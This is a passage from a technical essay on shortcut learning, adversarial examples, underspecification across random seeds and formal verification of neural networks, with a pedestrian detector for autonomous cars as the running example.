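As the correlation grew stronger, an image's JPEG setting became easier to predict from the network's features and interfered more with recognising the content. At zero correlation, the setting could be predicted from the features little better than by guessing. Strong correlations reduced accuracy on ordinary test images, but weak ones caused no noticeable drop. On test images compressed by the same rule as the training images, however, accuracy increased with the correlation. Someone who tested only on those images would have wrongly concluded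 that the networks trained with the strongest correlations were the best.

Such correlations also occur without anyone's intervention. In about 40 million captioned web images, Stojnić and colleagues found that football pictures tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. They trained networks on three subsets of 6.4 million images each, in which the correlation between camera settings and topics was 0.396, 0.255 and 0.166 on a scale from 0 to 1. Camera type interfered most with recognition in the networks trained on the subset with the strongest correlation.

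Gauerhof and colleagues considered their image format requirement satisfied because the three cameras used for JAAD had a resolution compatible with that of their car's camera. But compatible resolution isn't enough when collecting street images. If one camera had filmed most of the crowded streets and another most of the empty ones, a network might learn to associate the first camera with pedestrians. Looking at the pictures wouldn't reveal this, but a table of pedestrian counts for each camera might.

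Stojnić and colleagues reduced the effect by randomly changing the colours of the training images, blurring them and turning some grey. They also added a layer to networks that others had already trained. The layer makes JPEG settings harder to recover, and it reduced the networks' sensitivity to other traces too. Engineers may therefore be able to weaken many related shortcuts without identifying each one.

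### Models trained on the web

In 2025, Yang and colleagues examined whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, still rely on shortcuts despite training on enormous and varied datasets. They started with 11,225 questions from existing tests that GPT-4o, then a leading model, had answered wrongly. They used GPT-4o to flag the errors that a misleading cue might have caused, and people checked the flagged errors, which left 194 questions.

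For each case, Yang and colleagues generated ten images with the suspected cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept the 124 cases in which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by at least 30 percentage points. In one case, a model incorrectly identified a person walking with ski poles as skiing.

None of the 15 models they tested answered more than 37.9 per cent of the 124 original questions correctly, which is below the 40.7 per cent expected from random guessing. On other questions from the same tests, the models scored between 64 and 85 per cent. The low scores exaggerate the problem because Yang and colleagues had selected the 124 questions from one model's errors. These questions were about 0.2 per cent of the 55,911 they came from, but that share cannot be used to estimate how common shortcuts are, because the selection was strict and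 began only with errors. The paired images are better evidence that the cues mattered, although the 30-point rule also selected for large effects.

Telling the models to look out for misleading cues helped, but the best result on the original questions was only 51.6 per cent. Further training helped more. One small model improved from 35.2 to 78.4 per cent on cues absent from that training, but its overall performance fell by 14 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models' normal performance depends partly on shortcuts. Likewise, in the zebra example, a classifier that ignored the stripes would be right on only 90 per cent of the old test images instead of 95.

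Developers have since replaced all the models in this study with stronger ones, so the scores are weak evidence about the newest systems. But *SPELUNKA* (2026), citing earlier work, still describes vision-language models as prone to spurious correlations, and it proposes a way to find these correlations without specifying a classification task in advance. A pedestrian detector's task is known, which makes the search easier, but the list of possible cues is still open-ended.

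### When the right feature is already there

A detector that relies on zebra stripes may also have learned to recognise a body. Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks often learn the relevant feature even when they rely on another. They used Waterbirds, an artificial dataset of bird pictures pasted onto photographs of land or water. The network had to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and 95 per cent of the birds in the training images appeared on the matching background.

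The resulting network was only 73.8 per cent accurate on its worst group of birds, those with the most misleading backgrounds. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its worst-group accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, close to the 95.5 per cent of a network trained only on birds without backgrounds. Even a network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background achieved 94 per cent on the grey images, compared with 38.4 per cent on the originals. These networks had learned what the birds looked like but relied too heavily on the background. Their training had also started from weights learned on ImageNet, which may have supplied some of their knowledge of birds.

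The last layer of such a network adds up the weighted features, much as the pedestrian classifier adds the log-odds for stripes and shape, so retraining that layer alone can repair the network. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers and replaced the last with one trained on a small set of images in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent. In a similar test on hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were rare, it rose from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent.

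In the zebra example, the same procedure would set the weight on stripes to zero and leave the weight on body shape at 2.20. The pedestrian who has the body shape but is away from the crossing would then get a probability of 0.90. Accuracy on the old test set would fall from 95 to 90 per cent. Similarly, the Waterbirds network's average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent. A team that judged its networks only by such an average would reject the repair.

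Retraining the last layer can't recover a feature that the earlier layers don't compute. In the experiment with two-part images, the harder feature, a car or truck, was difficult to recover when the digit above it always agreed with it. When an image's shape and texture conflicted, a standard ImageNet network followed the shape 21.4 per cent of the time. A new last layer raised this to 34.0 per cent, but training the whole network on images without the usual textures raised it to 81.4 per cent.

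Le and colleagues tried the method on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases in their collection showed coloured patches stuck to the patient's skin, but none of the malignant ones did. To balance the groups, they pasted patches onto some malignant images. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4 to 85.8 per cent, and lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3 to 77.7 per cent.

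Le and colleagues also examined individual neurons, using maps of the image regions to which each one responded. Some responded mainly to the lesion and others mainly to the patch. A third group responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but switched to the patch when there was one. The new last layer can only raise or lower the weight of such a neuron as a whole, so it can't keep the response to the lesion and remove the response to the patch. They caution that the maps may be inaccurate and that their findings may not apply to other data.

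Their accuracy figures also give reason to doubt that the network treated patches as strong evidence of a benign lesion. If it had, pasting patches onto malignant lesions should have lowered the share it recognised. Before retraining, it recognised 65.0 per cent of them with a pasted patch, practically the same as without one. After retraining, it recognised 98.6 per cent with a patch, far more than without one. Perhaps the pasted patches looked different from real ones and the new last layer learned to use the difference, in which case retraining would have introduced a new shortcut.

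Other researchers had found that retraining the last layer could help even when the new data had the same imbalance as the old, so it seemed to protect against shortcuts without anyone having to identify them. Hill and colleagues tested explanations for this in 2025 and concluded that the improvement came mainly from a better balance between the groups. Retraining the last layer brought no improvement when the balance was the same as in the original training. Some methods balance the groups indirectly, by giving more weight to images that the first network got wrong. For the pedestrian detector, these would include people away from crossings, but also wrongly labelled images, so the method could reinforce the labelling errors.

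Retraining is thus an easy way to fix a shortcut that somebody has identified, or one to which the data contain exceptions. If every pedestrian in the collection stood at a crossing, reweighting the images could not teach the model to distinguish people from the crossing's stripes. The team would have to find images from other sources, and it would need a reason to look for them.

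## Features that arise arbitrarily in the data

The stripes behind a pedestrian and the fire engine beside a firefighter are shortcuts that a person can identify. Gauerhof, Munk and Burton also write that learned features "do not have to represent physical properties, but may occur arbitrarily" within the data. They do not give an example or explain what they mean by "arbitrarily".

"Arbitrarily" could mean at least three things here. A feature might match the labels in the collected images by coincidence. It might predict the labels in new images too, but be something people cannot see or name. Or it might be one of several features that would have worked equally well, so that the random starting weights determine which one the network uses. An engineer would need different evidence to detect each kind.

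### Coincidences in a finite sample

Suppose a team has *n* images, half of them with a pedestrian, and *d* candidate features that have nothing to do with pedestrians or with each other. In an unlimited collection, every feature would have a correlation of zero with the label. In a finite one, the measured correlations scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*, and the largest of them grows with the number of features:

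*r*ₘₐₓ ≈ √(2 ln *d* / *n*)

If a million features are all unrelated to the label, the strongest correlation between any one of them and the label in 1,000 images will be about 0.17 by chance. A yes-or-no feature with that correlation agrees with the label in 58 per cent of the images, instead of the 50 per cent expected of an unrelated feature. A classifier can combine many such features. A majority vote among the 101 that fit best would be right on about 90 per cent of the 1,000 training images, but on only 50 per cent of new ones. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) uses simulated variables to show that a variable independent of all the others can still correlate very highly, in the sample, with the best combination of just four of them. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) derives how large such correlations become by chance, so that researchers can compare their own findings with that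 figure.

Collecting four times as many images halves the largest chance correlation. Adding features raises it only slowly, and even a trillion features would raise it only from 0.17 to 0.24. Chance correlations are therefore a minor problem on average in large datasets. An ordinary test set reveals those that remain, because a chance correlation in one set of images rarely recurs in another.

Even in a large dataset, an irrelevant feature can match a rare group by coincidence. Suppose a large collection contains only 20 pictures of people in wheelchairs. Of a million irrelevant features that each appear in half of all images, about one will appear in all 20 pictures, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. If the test set contains two pictures of people in wheelchairs, there is a one in four chance that this feature appears in both, which would make it look relevant.

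### Networks that memorise random labels

A network builds its features during training instead of choosing them from a fixed list. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested how much a network can fit by assigning a random label to every training picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Nothing in a picture now indicated its label, so a network could reduce its training error only by memorising individual pictures.

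After training on random labels, one of their networks, with about 1.65 million weights, reproduced the labels of 100 per cent of the training images but labelled only 9.78 per cent of the test images correctly, about what guessing would achieve. With the true labels and the same settings, it labelled 100 per cent of the training images and 85.75 per cent of the test images correctly. Training on random labels took only slightly longer. The networks also fitted images of pure noise, and a larger network fitted 95.20 per cent of a million random labels from ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

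Zhang and colleagues proved that even a simple two-layer network with 2*n* + *k* weights can fit any labels for *n* examples of *k* numbers each. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, of 3,072 numbers each, about 103,000 weights are enough, and their network had 16 times as many.

This matters for the guarantees that statistics can offer. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to a network's error on its own training images. For that, one needs a bound that covers every function the network could have become. A common one uses the *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the functions *h* in the model class can match random labels *σ*ᵢ of +1 and −1:

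E[max over *h* of (1/*n*) Σ *σ*ᵢ*h*(*x*ᵢ)]

The true error can exceed the training error by an amount that grows with this number. If a network can match any labels, the number is close to 1, and the bound allows every error rate up to 100 per cent.

The experiment also weakens some of the evidence that Gauerhof, Munk and Burton propose. To support the claim that overfitting is sufficiently reduced, they ask developers to document measures such as data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and dropout (switching off random neurons during training). Such a record is weak evidence, because Zhang and colleagues found that these measures often help but are neither necessary nor sufficient. Without any of them, their network still got 85.75 per cent of the test images right, compared with about 89 per cent when they added randomly cropped images. With such measures in use, the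 ImageNet network still fitted about 90 per cent of the random labels.

This result does not show that networks also memorise when the labels are true. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that the result is compatible with networks generalising, but shows that network size alone cannot explain why they do. An explanation also has to involve the data, the training algorithm or properties of the weights that training finds. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle that a perfect fit to the training data can coexist with a low error on new data.

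A network trained on random labels can still learn features that are not arbitrary. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports experiments in which networks were trained first on random labels and then on fresh images with real labels. Depending on the settings, the first stage helped or hurt the second. The networks had evidently learned something about photographs in general, although their later layers had sometimes become too specialised in the memorised images.

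### Patterns that people cannot see

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. Gauerhof, Munk and Burton mention road signs altered in ways that a person would not recognise as manipulation, and note that nobody had a general solution. Many researchers regarded such errors as aberrations, caused by overfitting or by the huge number of possible images. If they were right, the features behind the errors would be chance correlations.

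Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed a different explanation. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. With a label *y* of +1 or −1, the feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label:

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ *ρ*, for some *ρ* > 0

It is *robustly useful* if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst permitted change *δ* to each image:

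E[min over *δ* of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] ≥ *γ*, for some *γ* > 0

A *non-robust* feature is useful but loses its usefulness under attack. In an invented example, every pixel of a 10,000-pixel image is 0.03 units brighter if there is a pedestrian and 0.03 darker if there isn't, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Nobody could see this difference. But averaging all the pixels reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, so a classifier that uses the average is right 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker who darkens every pixel by 0.06, a small fraction of the noise, moves the average for a pedestrian from +0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier then almost always misses the pedestrian.

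To test whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered every training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it as that class. A slightly altered photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat". To a person, nearly all the labels looked wrong. In one version, they chose the new class at random. In the other, each original class always led to the same new one, so everything a person could see in the images pointed to the wrong answer. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal photographs with normal labels.

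| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on normal test images from a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a network that had learned to associate the visible dog with the label "cat" would do even worse. The invisible changes must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the true labels of normal photographs, which a chance correlation could not do.

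### The dispute over these patterns

The journal *Distill* published several comments on this experiment, with replies. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations might also contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features. He trained a simple classifier that could use only such features. With the randomly chosen classes, it reached 23.5 per cent on normal test images, so robust features explain some of the success in that version. With the fixed classes, it reached only 6.81 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The fixed-class result of 43.7 per cent is therefore the more convincing of the two CIFAR-10 results, although it is lower.

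Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, suggested that the second network might only be recovering what the first had learned, because the first determined which alterations went with which label. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) pointed out in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, that the experiment also works when the two networks have different structures, so the second cannot be copying the first's weights. The second network can still learn the same features, but they would help it with normal photographs only if they were predictive there.

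The most important objection came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He looked for alterations that would deceive one network but not ten others with the same structure and different random starting weights. These deceived the target network in 98.6 per cent of cases and a newly trained network in only 0.8 per cent. With the standard method of attack, the figures were 99.6 and 52.1 per cent. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his own alterations, the new network correctly classified 2.5 per cent of the normal test images. Such adversarial examples exploit peculiarities of a single network and contain nothing useful to other networks.

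Nakkiran also constructed a case in which overfitting alone makes a network vulnerable. The images are either all black or all white, with a little noise in the pixels, and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. A simple rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a network until it fitted nearly all of 10,000 labels, including the wrong ones. It then changed its answer for almost every test image after a change of 0.01. When he stopped training before the network began to fit the wrong labels, it was robust.

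Engstrom and colleagues accepted these findings. They had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that removing the faults of individual networks would therefore not eliminate them all. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still makes this distinction, separating adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one set of weights.

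Whether the predictive patterns should be called useful is more contentious. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) think a useful feature should help with more than one way of learning. They made two versions of CIFAR-10, one with mainly robust features and one with mainly non-robust features. They trained networks on each version using labels and using three methods that do not need labels, such as reconstructing hidden parts of an image. They then measured how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned, as a fraction of the same method's result with normal images. The lowest fraction across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger collection, the figures were 0.672 and 0.134.

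Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. Their data support this, but a method that never uses labels during training is unlikely to learn a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting them. A pedestrian detector that learns from labels will still use these patterns because they remain predictive. The study does cast doubt on Ilyas and colleagues' report that networks became much more robust when they trained on images with only robust features, since little of this robustness remained under a stronger attack.

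They also found that adversarial examples usually deceived networks that had a different structure but learned in the same way, and rarely deceived networks that had learned in another way. An engineer who adds a second network as a backup might therefore gain more by changing how it learns than by changing its structure. However, this evidence concerns deliberate attacks, and networks that learn differently could still make everyday errors on the same inputs.

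### Invisible but not arbitrary

A pattern that predicts pedestrians in new images from the same source must come from something about that source, which may be the texture of clothing, the optics of the camera or the compression of the file. Stojnić and colleagues traced invisible cues to JPEG settings and types of camera. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that accompany meaningful ones, while others respond to artefacts of the dataset. Vulnerability to attack aside, an engineer would have little reason to object to a detector that uses the fine texture of fabric, but a trace of the camera might disappear if the next model of car has a different camera.

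Nobody can tell the two apart by looking. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use such patterns in their own classifications if they could recognise them. If they would, the limitation is in human eyesight, not the network. A safety requirement does not depend on the answer, because the car has to work in a world that people have designed for human eyesight. A driver expects two road signs that look the same to mean the same thing, even if their images differ at the pixel level.

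### The same score from different networks

Training can also leave open which features a network uses. Suppose that body shape and zebra stripes always occur together in the training images and agree with the label 99 per cent of the time. As in the earlier example, a classifier adds up the two weighted cues. Since the cues always agree, every training step changes both weights by the same amount, and any difference between the random starting weights remains:

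| | Starting weights (stripes, shape) | Weights after training | Probability for a person away from a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 1.0, −0.5 | 3.0, 1.5 | 0.18 |
| Second run | −0.5, 1.0 | 1.5, 3.0 | 0.82 |

The classifiers give exactly the same answers on images like those in the collection, because each classifier's weights add up to 4.5. Testing on such images therefore can't show which one is safer. On a country road, only the second would detect the pedestrian.

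*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this underspecification and contrasts it with *structural* failure. In a structural failure, using a shortcut improves accuracy on the training data, so every network trained on that data should have the same defect. The failure was structural in the earlier version of the zebra example, where the stripes were the better predictor.

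To look for underspecification in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices in training. The researchers then tested all 50 on ordinary images, strongly distorted images and ObjectNet, a collection of photos of objects in unusual positions and settings.

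| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.11 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The 50 networks' scores varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a network's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on pixelated ones. But pixelation lowered scores by 56 percentage points on average, so most of the drop was common to all the networks and the seed determined only a small part of it.

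Two of these networks had almost the same score on the ordinary images but gave different answers on 16 per cent of them. On ObjectNet, they disagreed on 51 per cent. A manufacturer that retrains its detector with a new seed may therefore get one that has the same error rate but misses different people.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar effects in systems designed for real use. They trained ten networks to detect eye disease from photographs of the retina. Two of them had nearly identical calibration for the four types of camera in the training data, but clearly different calibration for a fifth. They also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions had similar accuracy, but when the sentences mentioned a profession and a man or a woman, the correlation between the judgements and the actual share of women in each profession ranged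 from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions. The seed therefore determined how strongly a network relied on a particular shortcut. Some of the other evidence is weaker, such as a test on skin diseases in which the differences between networks could have been due to chance for most skin types.

This problem can also arise outside machine learning. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a simple epidemic formula with a transmission rate *β* and an average duration of infection *D*. Early on, the number of cases grows at the rate *β* − 1/*D*, and the data determine only this difference. A rate of 0.5 per day with a duration of 4 days gives 0.25, and so does a rate of 0.3 with a duration of 20 days. Both pairs fit the early cases equally well, but the first predicts that 15 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts 53 per cent. An epidemiologist can choose between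 them by observing how long patients stay infectious, because *D*, unlike a single weight in a network, has a meaning of its own.

Retraining with several seeds can reveal underspecification but cannot rule it out. D'Amour and colleagues regard their method as conservative because a few seeds cover only a small part of what training could have produced. The retrained networks can also all give the same answer in a case about which none has any information, as Young's experiment with eight networks showed.

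### Whether large networks converge

The random seed would matter less if different networks ended up with the same features. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are becoming more alike in this way. A network's *representation* of an image or a sentence is the list of numbers that one of its layers computes for it. They found that as vision and language models grow, their representations increasingly place the same items close together and the same items far apart. They suggest that the models are converging on a common statistical model of reality.

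One way to measure such agreement is to find each item's ten nearest neighbours in each representation and count how many appear in both sets. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) uses a measure of this kind and cites several earlier studies in which networks with different starting weights developed similar features.

Critics question what these measures capture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. On a scale where 1 means identical representations, trained models had a similarity of 0.612, while untrained models with random weights had a similarity of 0.864. Some of the agreement must therefore come from the models' common structure. The paper limits the hypothesis without rejecting it, arguing that models converge in how they represent their inputs but not in how they reason about them.

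*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more philosophical objection to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, arguing that statistical similarity cannot settle what a representation is about. For example, a detector that responds to people and one that responds to people or statues could have identical representations on a dataset without statues. The paper warns that the hypothesis risks mistaking a spurious correlation for a genuine representation. It also cites *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026), which challenges the hypothesis on technical grounds. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), there is no consensus yet on what the representations are converging to.

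Even if Huh and colleagues are right, the consequences for safety are limited. Two representations can be very similar on average and still differ in the rare situations that cause accidents. In the study by D'Amour and colleagues, the accuracy of a larger type of network trained on far more data still varied with the seed, by 1.9 percentage points on images with altered contrast but only 0.09 on ordinary ones. Convergence would also not prevent a shortcut that every network learns. If all detectors learned to rely on zebra stripes, they would all miss pedestrians where there are no stripes.

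### Where the word "arbitrary" fits

Each of the three phenomena breaks a different assumption, and different evidence reveals it:

| | Does the feature predict the label in new images from the same source? | Do other networks use it? | Invalid assumption | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance correlation | No | Only if they train on the same images | A pattern in the sample also exists in the source | New images, with enough from every rare group |
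| Imperceptible pattern | Yes | Often, if they learn in the same way | Images that look alike to people are alike to the network | Small, deliberate changes to the image |
| Feature that depends on the seed | Yes | Some do and some don't | Networks with the same test score behave alike in use | Several retrained networks under unusual conditions |

Chance correlations fit the 2018 wording best because they arise arbitrarily in the data and need not represent anything physical. Ordinary testing also handles them better than the other kinds of feature, except in rare groups. Imperceptible patterns are not arbitrary, since they recur in new images and independent networks find them. Calling them arbitrary could mislead engineers into expecting more data of the same kind to remove them.

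When the learned feature depends on the random seed, the choice between features is arbitrary. Stripes and body shapes are both physical, and both predict the label in the collected images. The arbitrariness comes from the training process, whereas Gauerhof, Munk and Burton describe it as coming from within the data. This is probably the most serious of the three cases for their argument, because even if a developer writes a complete specification, collects correctly labelled images and passes every test on similar ones, the detector's safety may still depend on the random seed.

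## What verification and testing can and cannot show

If safety can depend on a random seed, engineers have to check the particular network that training produced. Whether they try to prove something about it or test it, they need something to compare it with. Poddey and colleagues restrict verification to checks against descriptions that someone could, in principle, write down completely. So engineers can verify a pedestrian detector only as far as they have such a description of a pedestrian.

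### What stands in for a definition of "pedestrian"

In 2020, Gauerhof and her colleagues wrote detailed requirements for the car that has to stop at British crossings. Some of them are precise. The detector must place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position, and it must not miss anyone in more than one of five frames. In the data, the box around a pedestrian must contain the whole person and be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that could do so.

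The requirements are much vaguer about who counts as a pedestrian. The images must show people "of a type that may use crossings on UK roads", in a sufficient range of ages, sizes, gaits and poses, and the labels must be correct. Readers understand this description because they already know what a pedestrian is, but nobody could use it to calculate whether a given grid of pixels contains one.

That leaves the labelled images, which explicitly specify the correct output, but only for those exact images. Formal verification can extend each label to a small region of similar images.

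### Proving that small changes do not matter

Let *x* be an image, stored as a list of brightness values between 0 and 1, and let *f*(*x*) be the class to which the network gives the highest score. The network is *locally robust* at *x* with radius *ε* if

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ with |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for all pixels *i*

A robustness certificate is a proof that a model's prediction stays the same when no part of the input changes by more than a set amount, *ε*. With *ε* = 2/255, each pixel of an image can be up to two of the usual 256 brightness levels lighter or darker. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels then has about 10⁶⁹⁹⁰ variants, far too many to test.

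Many networks use the function max(0, *z*), known as ReLU, which passes on a positive sum *z* and replaces a negative one with zero. Once a solver fixes which of these two cases applies to each neuron, the whole network is a linear function, and standard methods can find its lowest value in a given region of inputs. The solver can therefore cover every input in the region by handling each combination of cases separately, but *n* neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations.

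A network with one input and two neurons shows how to avoid most of this work. The input *x* lies between −1 and 1, and the margin *m* is the score of the correct class minus that of its rival:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*), *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*), *m* = 1.5 − *h*₁ − *h*₂

The certificate requires *m* to be positive throughout. Splitting proves this in two cases. If *x* is positive, *h*₂ is zero and *m* is 1.5 − *x*, which is at least 0.5. If *x* is negative, the same holds with the neurons exchanged.

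A method that needs less computation calculates a range for each neuron separately. Both *h*₁ and *h*₂ lie between 0 and 1, so *m* is at least −0.5. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because it allows both neurons to be 1 at once, which can't happen.

Linear bounds keep track of the connection. Between −1 and 1, *h*₁ never rises above the line (*x* + 1)/2, and *h*₂ never rises above (1 − *x*)/2. When the solver adds the two lines, *x* cancels and the sum is 1, so *m* is at least 0.5. This proves the property without splitting.

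In a deep network, such bounds become looser from layer to layer. If they are too loose for a proof, the solver uses a procedure called branch and bound. It splits one neuron or the range of one input, calculates new bounds for each half, drops the parts for which the bounds suffice, and keeps splitting the rest. The number of cases can still grow very large, and solvers often run out of time before finding a proof or a counterexample.

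### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

An early success in verification involved ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, and each neuron can be active or inactive, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. In 2017, Katz and colleagues checked properties of these networks with Reluplex, a solver that delays splitting a neuron into its two cases for as long as possible. One property was that a network must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

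The networks' five inputs describe the position and movement of the two aircraft. Because each input has a meaning, engineers could write down a whole class of dangerous encounters as ranges of numbers, which they can't do with the pixels of a street scene.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original ACAS Xu checks took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. In the competition, three tools each solved all 186 ACAS Xu tasks within a limit of 116 seconds per task, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47.

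The competition has also grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 sets of tasks in the main track. A year later there were 13 tools and 24 sets, with 3,373 tasks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent, by combining linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor.

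Nearly a third of the tasks concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters, so the total says little about cameras. The sets closest to driving, and the largest network, give a more mixed picture:

| Task set | What the tools had to prove | Result of α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Object detector (a reduced version of YOLOv2) | At least one box still finds the same object after small changes to the image | 66 proofs in 72 tasks |
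| Traffic signs | The sign keeps its class after small changes to the pixels | No proofs and 36 counterexamples in 45 tasks |
| Indoor objects | The object keeps its class when the camera moves or turns very slightly | 93 proofs and 6 counterexamples in 100 tasks |
| VGG-16, with 138 million parameters | The image keeps its class after changes to between one and all of its 150,528 input values | 18 proofs in 18 tasks |

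In 2018, Gauerhof, Munk and Burton ruled out formal verification for their pedestrian detector. Network size is less of an obstacle now, since tools can prove some properties of a network with 138 million parameters. They can also handle a simple object detector, but it takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. The camera that Gauerhof and her colleagues chose in 2020 delivers images of 1,280 by 960 pixels, about 450 times as many.

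The regions covered by these proofs are also tiny. For the indoor objects, Ladner and colleagues give the example of a camera movement of a hundredth of a millimetre. By comparison, a camera on a car travelling at 50 km/h moves 46 centimetres between consecutive frames of a 30-frame-per-second video.

Developers can train networks to be easier to certify, but these networks are less accurate. One such network classified 83.5 per cent of the small photographs in CIFAR-10 correctly, compared with about 95 per cent for an ordinary network. The tools could certify 66.0 per cent of its answers as both correct and robust at a radius of 2/255. A network trained for a radius of 8/255 classified 57.2 per cent of the photographs correctly, and the tools could certify 35.5 per cent of its answers at that radius.

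Faster solvers have also not made it easier to describe all the images the detector might receive. A certificate applies only to one image and its near copies, so no number of certificates can prove a claim about all pedestrians.

### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is itself a program that may contain mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools received penalties in the main track for wrong answers or for missing or invalid counterexamples. One tool had 955 penalties, many of them caused by a late programming error. Another had 94, and α,β-CROWN had one. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it in two months.

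Wrong proofs are harder to notice than wrong counterexamples, which anyone can check by running the network. On a set of 200 tasks with small vision transformers, one tool reported 200 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 123. All 200 may be correct, but the set's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a tool that labelled every network robust might have done equally well. The designers of another set deliberately hid counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss, and α,β-CROWN received its penalty on that set.

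Rounding causes a further problem. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round after each step, in ways that depend on the hardware and software. If a margin is very close to zero, a proof about the mathematical network may not hold for the network that runs in the car. Applying the proof to the car therefore requires assuming that rounding does not affect the proven property. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is for tools to supply proofs that other programs can check, which would protect against errors in the verifier but would not remove this assumption.

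### A certificate for a detector that needs zebra stripes

A correct proof can still be about the wrong feature. In the earlier example, the classifier relied only on whether there were zebra stripes. Suppose it detects stripes when the light bars are on average more than 0.3 brighter than the dark ones. In a photograph of a pedestrian on a crossing, the paint has a brightness of 0.8 and the asphalt 0.3, a difference of 0.5, so the classifier detects stripes.

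With a radius of 8/255, or 0.031, the light bars can become at most 0.031 darker and the dark bars at most 0.031 lighter. The difference between them is then still at least 0.43, so the classifier detects the stripes in every permitted image. It therefore reports a pedestrian whatever happens to its body-shape cue, and the certificate is valid.

If the same person stands on plain asphalt, the difference is zero, and the permitted changes can raise it to at most 0.063. The classifier outputs "no pedestrian" for every image in this region too, so it is certifiably robust there even though its answer is wrong. On the original test set, where 95 per cent of the images followed the pattern, it could achieve a certified accuracy of 95 per cent if the contrast was similar throughout. A large pattern with strong contrast is hard to disturb, so a team choosing between networks by certified accuracy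 might favour the one that relied on the stripes.

A larger radius would not help. Erasing the stripes completely would require a radius of 0.25, which allows the paint to be darkened and the asphalt lightened until both have a brightness of 0.55. But changes of that size could also erase any person whose brightness differs from the background by less than 0.5. A good detector should change its answer when the person has disappeared, so it could not get a certificate at that radius.

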